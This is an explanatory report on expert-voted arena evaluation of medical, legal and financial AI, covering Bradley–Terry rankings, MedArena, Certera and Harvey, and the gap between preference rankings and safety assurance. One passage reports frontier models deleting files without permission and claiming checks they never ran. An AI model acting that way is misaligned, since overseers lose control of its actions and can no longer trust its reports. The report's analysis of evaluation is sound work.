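# Expert-voted evaluation of medical, legal and financial AI, and what it can assure

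## How arena evaluation works and what assurance asks for

Arena evaluation ranks AI models by having people compare their answers. A person types a question, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. A statistical model then combines many thousands of these choices into a ranking. Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at UC Berkeley and two other Californian universities opened in 2023, made the method popular for general-purpose chatbots. Since 2025, several groups have applied it to professional work, with clinicians (as on MedArena) or lawyers as voters. Adoption in finance has been slower. In these evaluations, an expert is a rater whose professional licence or experience the organisers have checked.

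A hospital or law firm can learn from such a ranking which system professionals like best but, because of how the votes work, not whether that system is good enough to rely on.

### From prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a visitor to Arena (the site's current name) asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The site picks two models at random and sends both the question. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site can pick new and leading models more often than others, and at least one model in every pair must be publicly available.

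The two answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep talking to both until a difference emerges, then choose either one as the winner, declare a tie, or reject both with a button marked "both are bad". This is a preference vote, one rater's choice between two answers, with ties allowed where the design permits. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count towards the ranking, so a model's reputation should not earn it votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a keyword filter that removes conversations in which a model or company name appears.

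Nobody tells the visitor what "better" means. Chiang and colleagues left this open on purpose because they saw little hope of holding so many voters to the same grading scheme, and choosing between two answers needs no shared scale. They did not use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, written in advance, against which a rater scores a single answer.

Arena then adds the vote to all the others and recomputes the scores. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to appear on the leaderboard. Arena shows its score with a confidence interval and a "rank spread", the best and worst positions it could hold given the models' intervals.

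### From votes to scores

Counting wins would be the obvious way to rank the models, but a model that happened to meet weak rivals would look stronger than it is. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each system one strength score, from which anyone can compute the chance that it beats any other. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, then

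P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If the two models are equally strong, the probability that A wins is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A becomes stronger relative to the other model. A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the actual votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair of models, so that frequently drawn pairs don't dominate the result.

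Because the method gives each model a single score, it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wanted this property for the site they launched with the post *Chatbot Arena*, because they could not expect to collect enough votes on every possible pair. But a single score assumes that strength is a single quality. A model that is excellent on heart disease and poor on drug doses gets a middling score, and readers can't see the difference from the score alone.

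Leaderboards usually print the strengths on the scale that chess players use, named after Arpad Elo. One unit of Bradley–Terry strength equals about 174 points on it (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). On an Elo-style scale, a lead of d points gives

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Smaller gaps mean less than they seem to. On the site's first leaderboard, in May 2023, Vicuna-13b led with 1,169 points and Koala-13b came second with 1,082. The gap is 87 points, and 10^(−87/400) is about 0.61, which makes P = 1/1.61, or 62%. The top model in the table could expect to lose nearly four in ten decisive votes against the runner-up. A 20-point lead works out at 53%, hardly better than a coin toss.

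That first table used Elo's procedure as well as his scale. After each vote, the site moved both models' ratings in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results, so an upset moved them more than a predictable win. This makes the ratings depend on the order of the votes, which suits chess players, whose skill changes over a career, but not models with fixed weights. The site later switched to Bradley–Terry, which analyses all the votes together. The University of Michigan (2025) dates the switch to December 2023.

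The win difference is a simpler summary that requires no statistical model. It is the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses. A system that wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20 has a win difference of 20 percentage points.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a student project within LMSYS, a research collective that had also built Vicuna. The first leaderboard ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes. The site moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024, and in April 2025 the team announced that LMArena would become a company. It shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its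 paid evaluations. In October it raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Arena's customers are largely the companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reported that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. It appealed to them partly because it used real questions at a time when multiple-choice tests no longer resembled what people did with chatbots. The press and buyers soon followed it too. Arena's data are also useful for training. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test set made from Arena-style prompts.

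Developers have an incentive to optimize for a ranking this important. Singh and colleagues counted 27 Meta models in private testing on the site before the release of Llama 4, when developers could withhold disappointing scores. Every score includes some random error, so the best score from many variants partly reflects luck. LMArena also described the Llama 4 version that Meta entered publicly as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Several of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* LMArena disputed parts of their case, saying that it shows the best models more often regardless of who makes them. The private testing itself is not in dispute. Arena's policy of April 2026 still permits developers to test several unreleased variants, but it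 marks a score earned before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### Relative rankings and absolute claims

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two models' strengths, a − b. Adding the same amount to every model's strength leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so Chiang and colleagues have to set one model's strength to zero by convention before they can compute the rest. No point on the scale marks where an answer becomes good enough to act on.

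Suppose two answers to a question about an appeal deadline both give the wrong date. Answer A is clear and well organised, answer B rambles, and nine out of ten lawyers vote for A. The vote establishes that lawyers prefer A to B, but a client who relies on A still loses the right to appeal.

Now compare a different sort of statement: "this tool misses a fatal drug interaction less than once in 1,000 cases". It mentions no rival. It names an error, a rate and a kind of case, and someone can show it to be false. Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system is good enough for a stated use, and it rests on statements of this second sort. The central quantity is the failure rate, the share of answers that experts rate as wrong or harmful beyond a stated threshold, whatever the rival answer was. (The structured argument that links such a claim to its evidence and to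 the doubts that remain is called an assurance case.)

A tool can rank first in an arena and still fall far short of a safety target. Suppose tool A misses 2 of every 100 fatal drug interactions and tool B misses 5. Pharmacists comparing them side by side will rightly favour A, which will rank first even though its miss rate is twenty times the target of one in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a tool's miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent cases without a miss, so a few hundred correct answers would not be enough.

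A voter who presses "both are bad" is making an absolute judgement, but the standard behind that judgement shifts over time. The best evidence is Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, which models a voter who picks the better of two answers unless both fall below a private threshold for what is acceptable. To test whether that threshold moves, Chen and colleagues used 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The same voters had become harder to please, and newcomers arrived harder to please than their predecessors had been.

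Rankings held steady while opinions of AI in general soured, but a "both are bad" vote from 2023 does not mean the same thing as one from 2024. This makes the votes a poor guide to whether answers meet an absolute standard. Chen and colleagues studied the general public, and the standards of licensed professionals with a settled idea of acceptable practice may drift less. Still, it is safer to write down the threshold for an acceptable answer before anyone sees one.

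Arena has begun to measure more than preference. Since July 2026 it has offered a leaderboard that combines votes with factual accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%, after labelling more than 2 million claims in models' answers. But Arena feeds both measures into a Bradley–Terry model, so a model's rank still depends on which other models it is compared with. Arena's Alignment Index of October 2026, which compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions of agent work, illustrates the gap between outranking other models and meeting a fixed standard. Arena named the highest scorers and, in the same announcement, warned that even frontier models delete files without permission and report checks they never carried out.

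Interpreting an absolute figure also requires a human baseline, which is the performance of qualified professionals on the same tasks, judged in the same way. A tool that misses one drug interaction in 1,000 is an improvement if pharmacists working without it miss three in 1,000, but it is worse than current practice if they miss one in 10,000. Arena votes between two models do not provide this baseline, because neither answer comes from a professional.

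### What medicine, law and finance have in common

The three fields differ in almost every detail of their work, but they make evaluation difficult in the same ways. First, errors can do serious harm. A missed drug interaction can kill a patient, a missed deadline can lose a case, and a misread loan agreement can leave a company without credit. A preference vote doesn't record how much the difference between two answers matters. A doctor who slightly prefers A's layout counts as much as one who noticed that B's dose would be lethal, so a ranking built from such votes can hide a rare disaster behind many minor preferences.

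The people who ask the questions usually cannot check the answers. Someone who asks for a poem can roughly judge the result, but someone who asks about two medicines does so because they do not know the answer. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is reassuring for the mix of questions the public asks a chatbot but much less so for a question about anticoagulants. Arena also publishes occupational leaderboards based on prompts associated with a given profession, but selecting prompts this way does not establish that members of the profession cast the votes.

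People who can check the answers are too scarce and expensive to cast 82 million votes. One alternative is an AI judge, a language model that votes or scores in place of a human rater. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes this practice as standard for open-ended tasks and cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. That result covered preferences about general chat, so it doesn't show that an AI judge would catch what a specialist would.

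Finally, many professional questions have no single right answer. Two good lawyers will draft the same clause differently, and two good doctors may treat the same bad back with exercise or with tablets. An answer key does not work for such questions because, as Chiang and colleagues argued, ground truth is sometimes unattainable. This is the best argument for asking experts to vote. But experts would still agree that some answers are wrong, such as a dose ten times too high.

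## Who runs expert-voted comparisons in medicine, law and finance

An expert-voted arena needs an organiser to find experts, confirm their credentials and give them a reason to vote. In medicine, researchers at Stanford do this with help from a networking company for doctors. In law, two businesses do it, and both sell services that their results could help promote. Finance seems to have no public arena of this kind. The organiser also chooses which systems take part and which results to publish, so anyone relying on a ranking needs to know who produced it and what they stand to gain.

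### Medicine: MedArena

MedArena opened to clinicians in early March 2025. It follows Arena's format and offers an optional box for explaining each vote. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models by 1 November 2025.

US clinicians can prove their status by signing in through Doximity or by entering a National Provider Identifier, the number that US healthcare providers use, which the site looks up automatically. Doximity, a networking service that more than 80% of US doctors have joined, offers the stronger check because it has already linked each account to a licence. Provider numbers are listed in a public registry, so a match doesn't by itself prove that the number belongs to the person who entered it. Clinicians outside the US must supply something like a national ID or an institutional email address, but nobody verifies it. Some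 of the 357 may therefore not be licensed clinicians, although people have little reason to lie to use a free comparison of chatbots.

The voters are generally experienced. About 62% had held a licence for at least five years, and more than 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians. The voters came from 106 subspecialties, so the panel is broad but has few voters in any one field. The top model for neurology questions ranked first by winning 8 of 13 comparisons.

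Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) gives clinicians free use of the models and, after 20 votes, a personal ranking of the ones they prefer. This attracted voters quickly but didn't keep them voting. MedArena collected more than 1,200 votes from over 300 clinicians by 23 April, about seven weeks after launch, but fewer than 400 more in the next six months. AI companies release models faster than MedArena collects the votes to rank them. The abstract of the MedArena paper puts Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top three, but the main table omits it, evidently because it had too few votes. All the leading models in that ranking are now several generations old.

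MedArena's questions will probably stay useful for longer than its ranking. About a third concerned medical knowledge or evidence, the material that licensing exams cover. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, such as how long a patient should take two antiplatelet drugs after a stent. In about a fifth, the clinician described a case and asked for a diagnosis or the next step. In the rest, clinicians wanted help with patient communication and paperwork, including an appeal to an insurer that had refused to pay for a heart drug. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the questions. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models at least once before voting. MedArena asks clinicians not to enter identifiable patient information, because the models' public connections do not comply with US health privacy law. This excludes questions that depend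 on a full medical record, which are an important part of hospital work.

Voters gave a reason for only 153 votes, just under 10%. Roughly a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, a fifth accuracy and a tenth references. When both answers are correct, voters can only choose between them on detail and presentation, so these figures don't show that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy. Some voters clearly checked the facts. One rejected both answers about a microscope image and noted that one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

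Other voters can't have checked the answers very closely. Half of the comparisons took 55 seconds or less, and a typical pair of answers ran to some 1,300 words (about 4,400 characters for the preferred answer and 3,800 for the rejected one). Fifty-five seconds is too short to read that much medical advice carefully, though some clinicians may have started reading before the timing began. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that voters may favour answers that are persuasive and wrong.

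MedArena also excludes OpenEvidence and DoxGPT, two assistants built for doctors that many clinicians use, because neither has an API (a connection that lets other software send it questions). A hospital therefore cannot use the ranking to choose between OpenEvidence and a general-purpose model. DoxGPT belongs to Doximity, which verifies many of MedArena's voters and employs one of the paper's authors. Without DoxGPT, MedArena does not have to rank its own partner's product, but the ranking also does not show how that product compares with the others.

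### Law: Certera and Harvey

Certera, which opened in beta in July 2026, applies the same format to legal questions. Its owner, Percipient, is an alternative legal services provider, a company that does work such as contract review for law firms and legal departments. According to the legal technology site LawNext, lawyers give their bar numbers when they register, and Percipient vets each registrant by hand. Law students and other legal professionals can also register, so a voter may not be a lawyer. The checks may also have had gaps at launch, because LawNext's reporter, the lawyer Bob Ambrogi, was apparently able to vote before he had finished registering.

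Certera started with far more models than MedArena. It had 55, including several Chinese ones. It passes each question to the models without adding its own instructions, so lawyers judge the models alone. But many lawyers use models inside legal products that add instructions, case-law databases and the firm's own documents, and Certera doesn't yet cover those products. Percipient's chief executive, Chad Main, hopes their makers will connect them to Certera.

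A new arena has too few votes for a stable ranking, so Percipient also ran public datasets through the platform, including yes-or-no case-law questions, citation checks and bar exam questions. These test accuracy directly, unlike preference votes, but a score that combines the two is hard to interpret. A model could lead because lawyers like its answers or because it is good at bar exams. Main gave LawNext a preview in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came first and some Chinese models did surprisingly well. Few lawyers were on the site at that point, so the datasets probably had a large effect on those rankings.

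Percipient charges lawyers nothing and pays the models' usage fees. Around the start of 2026 it began selling evaluation data and expert feedback to AI companies, and Main hopes to charge them for testing models on Certera before release. Percipient would then earn money from the companies whose models it ranks, as Arena already does.

Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, runs a private arena to guide its own development, described in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025). Each month Harvey takes hundreds of tasks from its own lawyers and its clients and has five to ten systems complete each one. Three to ten lawyers review every possible pair of outputs for a task, choose the one they prefer, or neither, and explain why. Harvey collects tens of thousands of votes a month this way. Five systems make ten pairs per task, so 100 tasks with five lawyers on each pair require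 5,000 votes.

Harvey's staff sort the explanations into four main groups: alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. If a lawyer prefers an answer because its citations made it easy to verify, and also likes its bold headings, the staff record trust as the main reason and presentation as a secondary one. The labels can reveal strengths that aren't visible in the overall score. For example, "deep research" models, which write long reports, tend to lose to other systems but do well on intelligence.

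This design is better than MedArena's in several respects. Every vote comes with a reason, all the systems do the same tasks, and several lawyers judge each pair, so Harvey can see where they disagree. Human lawyers sometimes compete too, which could provide the human baseline that other arenas lack. However, the results Harvey published in November 2025 cover only AI systems. In those results, lawyers preferred the newest version of Harvey's assistant to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 in 70% of comparisons.

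The weakness is that Harvey competes in the comparison while also selecting the tasks, organising the voting and publishing the results. Some of the tasks come from clients who already use its product, and these may favour the kinds of work it does well. De la Roche doesn't say whether the lawyers can tell which system wrote which answer. The 70% figure may still be right, and Harvey has good reason to want accurate results for its own engineers, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

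### General platforms that sort votes by profession

Arena uses a cheaper method, which is to classify the prompt without verifying the voter. It does this for its "expert" leaderboard and for eight occupational leaderboards, including medicine and healthcare, legal and government, and business, management and financial operations. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, one language model processes each prompt without the answers and labels it expert if it sounds like an expert's question. Another assigns the prompt to any of 23 fields that apply. About 5.5% of prompts are labeled expert.

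One of the prompts given the expert label asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might ask that, but so might a student who could not judge the answers. Arena's help page nevertheless describes the expert leaderboard as based on prompts by "expert contributors". LMArena was more careful in its original announcement, where it expected its labels to be noisier and less strict than those of human experts.

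The labels pick out a distinct set of votes, since the top 30 models span 84 points on the expert leaderboard, compared with an average of 56 in random samples with the same number of votes. People who ask harder questions evidently see larger differences between models. But a wide spread only shows that voters tend to agree with one another, and they could agree on an answer that a specialist would reject.

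In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 583,043 prompts from a chat application run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company that knows the professions of the application's users. Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the prompts about health, and legal professionals wrote 3.7% of those about law and policy. If Arena's visitors are similar to Scale's users, people outside medicine cast most of the votes on Arena's medical leaderboard.

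Scale's own arena, Showdown, falls between Arena and MedArena in how well it establishes voters' expertise. A language model reads the job title on each user's CV and assigns the user to one of 12 professions. A CV is weaker evidence than a licence, but it describes the voter and not just the question. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that only verified users can take part, with one account each. Users vote without pay, and Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale manager who says users see free access to leading models as a perk.

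The results suggest that it is worth checking who the voters are. Across about 108,000 comparisons, Gu and colleagues found that a voter's profession affected which models they preferred, even after allowing for the topic of the question. On coding tasks, for instance, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. This shows that sorting votes by topic is a poor substitute for knowing who voted. The published example concerns software, so it doesn't show how far doctors and patients disagree about medical answers.

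| Arena | Who votes | Check on the voter | Who supports it | Organiser's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedArena | Clinicians | Doximity account or provider number; none outside the US | Stanford researchers, with Doximity as partner | Research; Doximity has its own AI assistant |
| Certera | Lawyers, law students, other legal professionals | Bar number for lawyers, manual vetting | Percipient | Sells evaluation data to AI companies |
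| BigLaw Bench Arena | Lawyers chosen by Harvey | Harvey's own selection | Harvey | Sells one of the systems it ranks |
| Arena's occupational leaderboards | The public | None; a model labels the prompt | Arena, through paid evaluations | Earns money from companies it ranks |
| Showdown | Scale's contributors | Verified account; a model reads the CV | Scale AI | Sells data to AI developers |

Arena has also partnered with the company DataTecnica on BiomedArena, a separate track for biomedical discovery, which is closer to laboratory research than to patient care.

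### Finance: leaderboards without expert voters

As of December 2026, no public arena appears to collect votes from verified finance professionals. Several finance leaderboards exist, including two with "arena" in their names, but they measure other things.

AfterQuery's *FinanceArena* scores models on FinanceQA, a set of tasks written by finance practitioners. A model gets credit only if its answer exactly matches the reference answer. This suits calculations, such as the number of diluted shares outstanding, much better than the benchmark's "assumption-based" tasks, which require the model to fill in missing information with a defensible assumption. Two competent analysts could defend different assumptions, and expert votes would be most useful on these tasks. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. The leaderboard for these tasks shows scores from 20.3% to 54.1%, but the text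 beneath it gives an average of about 8.4% and, further down, less than 5%.

Aiera, a financial data provider, ranks models mainly by how well they answer research questions using its data. *The Aiera Leaderboard* (Healey, Black and Garrahan, 2026) gives this task 60% of the total score. The model connects to Aiera's server, and an AI judge calculates what share of the required facts its answer supports. The remaining 40% comes from automatic tests of numerical questions, summaries and sentiment. The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 46.9 out of 100 on research. Another, Qwen3-235B, scored 84 on numerical questions and 2.6 on research, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate its research ability. The leaderboard is of practical use to Aiera's customers, but it also serves as a demonstration of Aiera's product.

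A laboratory at Columbia University leads the Open FinLLM Leaderboard, in collaboration with the Linux Foundation and the AI platform Hugging Face. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 datasets in seven groups, with tasks ranging from extracting names from documents to credit scoring and predicting share prices. The leaderboard reports each model's average score across the tasks. Lin and colleagues treat such a ranking as separate from judging whether a system suits a particular use.

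Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, gives each model real money to trade and ranks the models by their returns, without using questions or voters. Profit is an objective measure, but over a few weeks it depends heavily on luck and the market's direction. It is also weak evidence of whether a model can read a loan agreement.

Finance professionals help evaluate AI, but mostly by writing the tests. Scale Labs' *PRBench Legal* describes a benchmark for finance and law with questions from 182 experts. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) covers four jobs, including investment banking associate, with tasks that would take an expert one to eight hours. The length of such tasks may be one reason no finance arena has appeared. Comparing two valuations of a company means going through both sets of calculations, which few bankers would do for free, whereas a doctor can compare two answers about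 a drug in a few minutes.

### Which institutions can be trusted with what

Every organiser described so far has a weakness, and these weaknesses follow a pattern. Guha, Zhang and colleagues describe that pattern for legal AI in *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, July 2026). They break an evaluation into six decisions and ask which of four kinds of institution could make each one well. Their analysis covers benchmarks of all kinds, but the same decisions arise in an arena.

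| Decision | Vendors | Buyers | Academics | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What tasks to test | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which examples to use | No | Yes | No | No |
| How to run the test | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| What to measure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which systems to include | No | No | No | Yes |
| What to publish | No | No | No | Yes |

Vendors fail on all six, even though they have money and technical skill, because each decision gives them a chance to favour their own product. Guha and colleagues give the example of a Thomson Reuters legal research tool. Academics found that it hallucinated in 33% of their test queries. The company replied that its internal tests showed an error rate of about 10%. Both figures could be correct if the tests used different questions, but only the academics had released theirs, so nobody could compare the two sets.

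Buyers such as law firms know the work and can test tools under realistic conditions, but they have little reason to share what they learn, because a firm that finds a better tool gains an advantage over its competitors. Academics have the technical skill and no product to sell, but they seldom see how lawyers use AI, can't access many commercial tools and lack the money to test the whole market. Journals also expect them to publish their test questions, which developers can then train on. Government agencies, courts and bar associations have a mandate to represent everyone but lack the expertise to build and run a test.

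No group in the table meets more than three of the six criteria. Buyers and public bodies each meet the three that the other misses, so a partnership between them would cover all six, at least on paper. No public body runs any of the arenas above, so the tasks, the systems and what gets published are all chosen by institutions that Guha and colleagues would not trust with those decisions.

Academics may not know what professionals ask AI, but the arena format reduces this problem because clinicians on MedArena bring their own questions. MedArena clearly has the other weaknesses in the academic column, especially the short list of systems.

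Guha and colleagues don't propose a single ideal organiser. They match the institution to the money available:

- With ample funding, one independent body runs everything itself and repeats the tests regularly. The model is the US standards agency NIST, which has evaluated face recognition since 1994. Vendors submit their systems, and NIST tests them on private data, so they cannot prepare for the questions.
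- With about a tenth of that, a coordinator brings the parties together and divides the work. Public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the procedures, law firms supply money and lawyers, and developers give technical support. Bar associations could reward lawyers who take part with credit towards their compulsory training. The precedent is MLPerf, a set of hardware tests that universities and companies have run together since 2018.
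- With about a tenth of that again, a funder pays for small, specific studies. These should concentrate on tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, since those users are the least able to test a tool for themselves.

The consortium looks like the most realistic of these for an expert arena, because law firms and hospitals employ the voters. But firms will join only if the tests cover their own kind of work, which may leave out tenants facing eviction and their lawyers. Firms may also insist on seeing the results before the public does, since otherwise their competitors would benefit without contributing. The analysis does not fully apply to medicine, where Guha and colleagues consider buyers more sophisticated and benchmarks more plentiful.

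### Private variants and selective release

An organiser's rules about which systems may enter and which scores it publishes matter because developers can exploit them without interfering with votes. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer who tests many versions privately and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If ten versions are equally good, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true value.

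The main dispute was over the size of this gain on Arena. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, private testing raised a score by more than 100 points. LMArena replied that the critics had chosen the simulation's amount of random variation arbitrarily, and put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead would win about 51.6% of decisive votes, so the effect is small by Arena's figures.

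The gain from entering several versions of a model and keeping only the best score would be considerably larger in an expert arena, where votes are scarce. The 95% interval for MedArena's top model runs from 35 points below its score to 45 above, which implies a standard error of about 20 points. A developer who could enter ten equally good versions there would gain about 30 points on average, more than the 25 points that separate first place from second in MedArena's main table. MedArena prevents this by including only models that are already on the market.

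LMArena also argued, correctly, that the bias disappears as new votes come in, because a version that scored well by luck in testing will not keep doing so. Correction through new votes works well for a site that collects millions of them. At MedArena's recent pace of a few hundred votes in six months, spread over a dozen models, an inflated score could outlast the model's time on the market.

Besides picking a version that scored well by luck, developers can use private testing to find the one whose style voters like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena's team called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That position is reasonable for a general chatbot but less so for a medical one, because the version clinicians like best after a quick look may not be the one that makes the fewest dangerous errors.

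In April 2025, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 in LMArena's rankings but released a different model to the public. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking therefore did not get the model that had been ranked. In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to tighten the rules.

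The critics also objected to the removal of models. According to The Decoder, they found that 205 of 243 models had been deactivated without explanation, although the site had officially marked only 47 as deprecated. Removals can distort the scores of the remaining models, since a Bradley–Terry ranking often compares two models through the opponents they have in common. The critics began their inquiry when they noticed that their own model, Aya Expanse, was appearing in fewer comparisons than its commercial rivals, according to an excerpt from their paper that Willison published.

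LMArena also said that large companies got no special treatment and that since January 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs several of the critics. That is a fair reply to the charge of favouritism, but it doesn't address the advantage that anyone gains from testing many versions. LMArena's stronger objection was that the critics had used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge to measure the benefit of training on Arena data. The result shows that such training helps a model please an AI judge, but human voters might respond less.

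Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer who wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. The public must be able to use the model within two weeks of the score appearing. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. These rules directly address what Meta did and the unexplained withdrawals.

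Arena still allows private tests, and at one point it counted more than 300 of them. It gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. Scale AI is stricter with Showdown, and promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its rankings or any similar data it has gathered in the previous 60 days. However, Meta, whose Llama models appear in the ranking, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025.

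Arena has a commercial reason to be fair. The investment research firm Sacra, in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, points out that the evaluations Arena sells use the same voting system as its public leaderboard, so they would lose their value if customers suspected that money could buy a better rank. That pressure works only when outsiders can see enough to become suspicious. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and the critics used what was public to build their case. Outsiders can't check Harvey's arena this way. Harvey tests several versions of its assistant every month and decides which results to publish, so readers can't tell whether the round it published in November 2025 was typical without seeing the other months.

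## Choosing the claim, the questions and the systems to compare

An organisation with a decision to make should start with that decision, work out which claim would settle it, and only then choose the questions and the systems to compare. Many arenas start instead with a list of models and a way of reaching voters. The choice of claim, questions and systems can reverse a result. In the summer of 2026, two teams compared the medical assistant OpenEvidence with leading general-purpose models, both using practising doctors as judges, and reached opposite conclusions.

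### From decision to claim

Buying a tool, releasing one and removing human review need different evidence. A hospital that will certainly buy one of two products mainly needs to know which is better, so a preference vote is a good start. A developer deciding whether to release a tool needs to know its failure rate. Removing human review requires the most evidence. While a pharmacist checks every answer, only the errors the pharmacist misses reach patients. Without those checks, every error reaches them, so the tool alone has to be at least as safe as the tool and the pharmacist were together.

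The claim should then name the task, the users and the exact product, including its version and settings, because settings can affect results a good deal. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, found stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. A prompt telling the model to inspect its own files removed them, and the improved instructions raised its win rate by five percentage points.

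A product can also do worse than the model inside it. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product that runs largely on the same model and could consult the course textbook. When law professors compared the two directly, they chose Gemini's answer about 60% of the time. A law firm that buys a product therefore can't rely on a ranking of the underlying models.

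Here is one claim for each field, with invented numbers:

- **Medicine:** When physicians at this hospital ask version 4.2 of the assistant, with web search on, about drug doses for adults with kidney disease, fewer than 1 answer in 500 contains a dose that two pharmacists independently judge likely to cause serious harm. The hospital's own pharmacists do no better on the same questions.
- **Law:** When employment lawyers at this firm ask the November 2026 release of the research tool about the law of one US state, at least 95% of answers cite the controlling statute or case. Fewer than 1 in 200 cite an authority that does not exist or is no longer good law.
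- **Finance:** When credit analysts upload a signed New York-law loan agreement to the current release, at its default settings, the tool lists every financial covenant, with the right threshold and test date, in at least 98% of agreements. An analyst checks each list before the credit committee sees it.

Each of these claims has limits that a buyer can see. The medical claim doesn't cover children, and the legal one doesn't cover disputes that span two states. The finance claim covers only work that an analyst checks, so evidence for it would not justify removing the analyst. The people accountable for errors should set the thresholds.

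### Where the questions come from

Live queries are the most direct evidence of what users want. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) built their question set, Real-POCQi, from queries that US physicians sent to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, when physicians submitted more than seven million. They dropped queries that might contain protected health information, follow-up questions, non-English queries, and requests for translation, summaries or paperwork. They then drew 100 of the remaining questions in each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without. A language model reworded each question slightly to remove identifying information and avoid verbatim copies. Physicians rated answers to 620 of these questions.

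The resulting set contains real questions, but it is selective. It includes the same number from every specialty, whatever each specialty's share of the traffic. It has no follow-up questions, so it can't test how well a tool performs when a doctor adds a complication. Most of the twenty examples that Feng and colleagues print are short look-ups, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. The doctors also chose to ask OpenEvidence these questions, and they may take other kinds elsewhere.

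On MedArena and Certera, voters bring their own questions. They know the background and want the answer, which is usually not true of hired raters. But the organiser can't control what gets tested, and rare dangers may never come up. If one question in 10,000 involved a fatal drug interaction, MedArena's 1,571 votes would most likely include none. Each question also usually appears only once, for one pair of models, so a second expert doesn't check the first one's vote.

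Constructed tasks solve both problems. The organiser can write fifty questions about fatal interactions and give them all to every system and to human professionals. Constructed tasks also work well for long documents. The data company Surge AI, for example, had physicians, lawyers, bankers and insurance adjusters write and grade 100 tasks based on the kinds of files they read at work, such as loan agreements and discharge summaries.

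The drawback is that the author of a task tends to explain it in too much detail. GDPval's prompts contain all the context the model needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. A busy banker's request is probably more like the shorter version.

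A careful evaluation would use live questions to estimate how often the tool fails in ordinary use, and constructed questions to look for rare, serious failures. It should report the two sets of results separately, because if half the test consists of constructed questions about fatal drug interactions, the overall failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Confidentiality and local law

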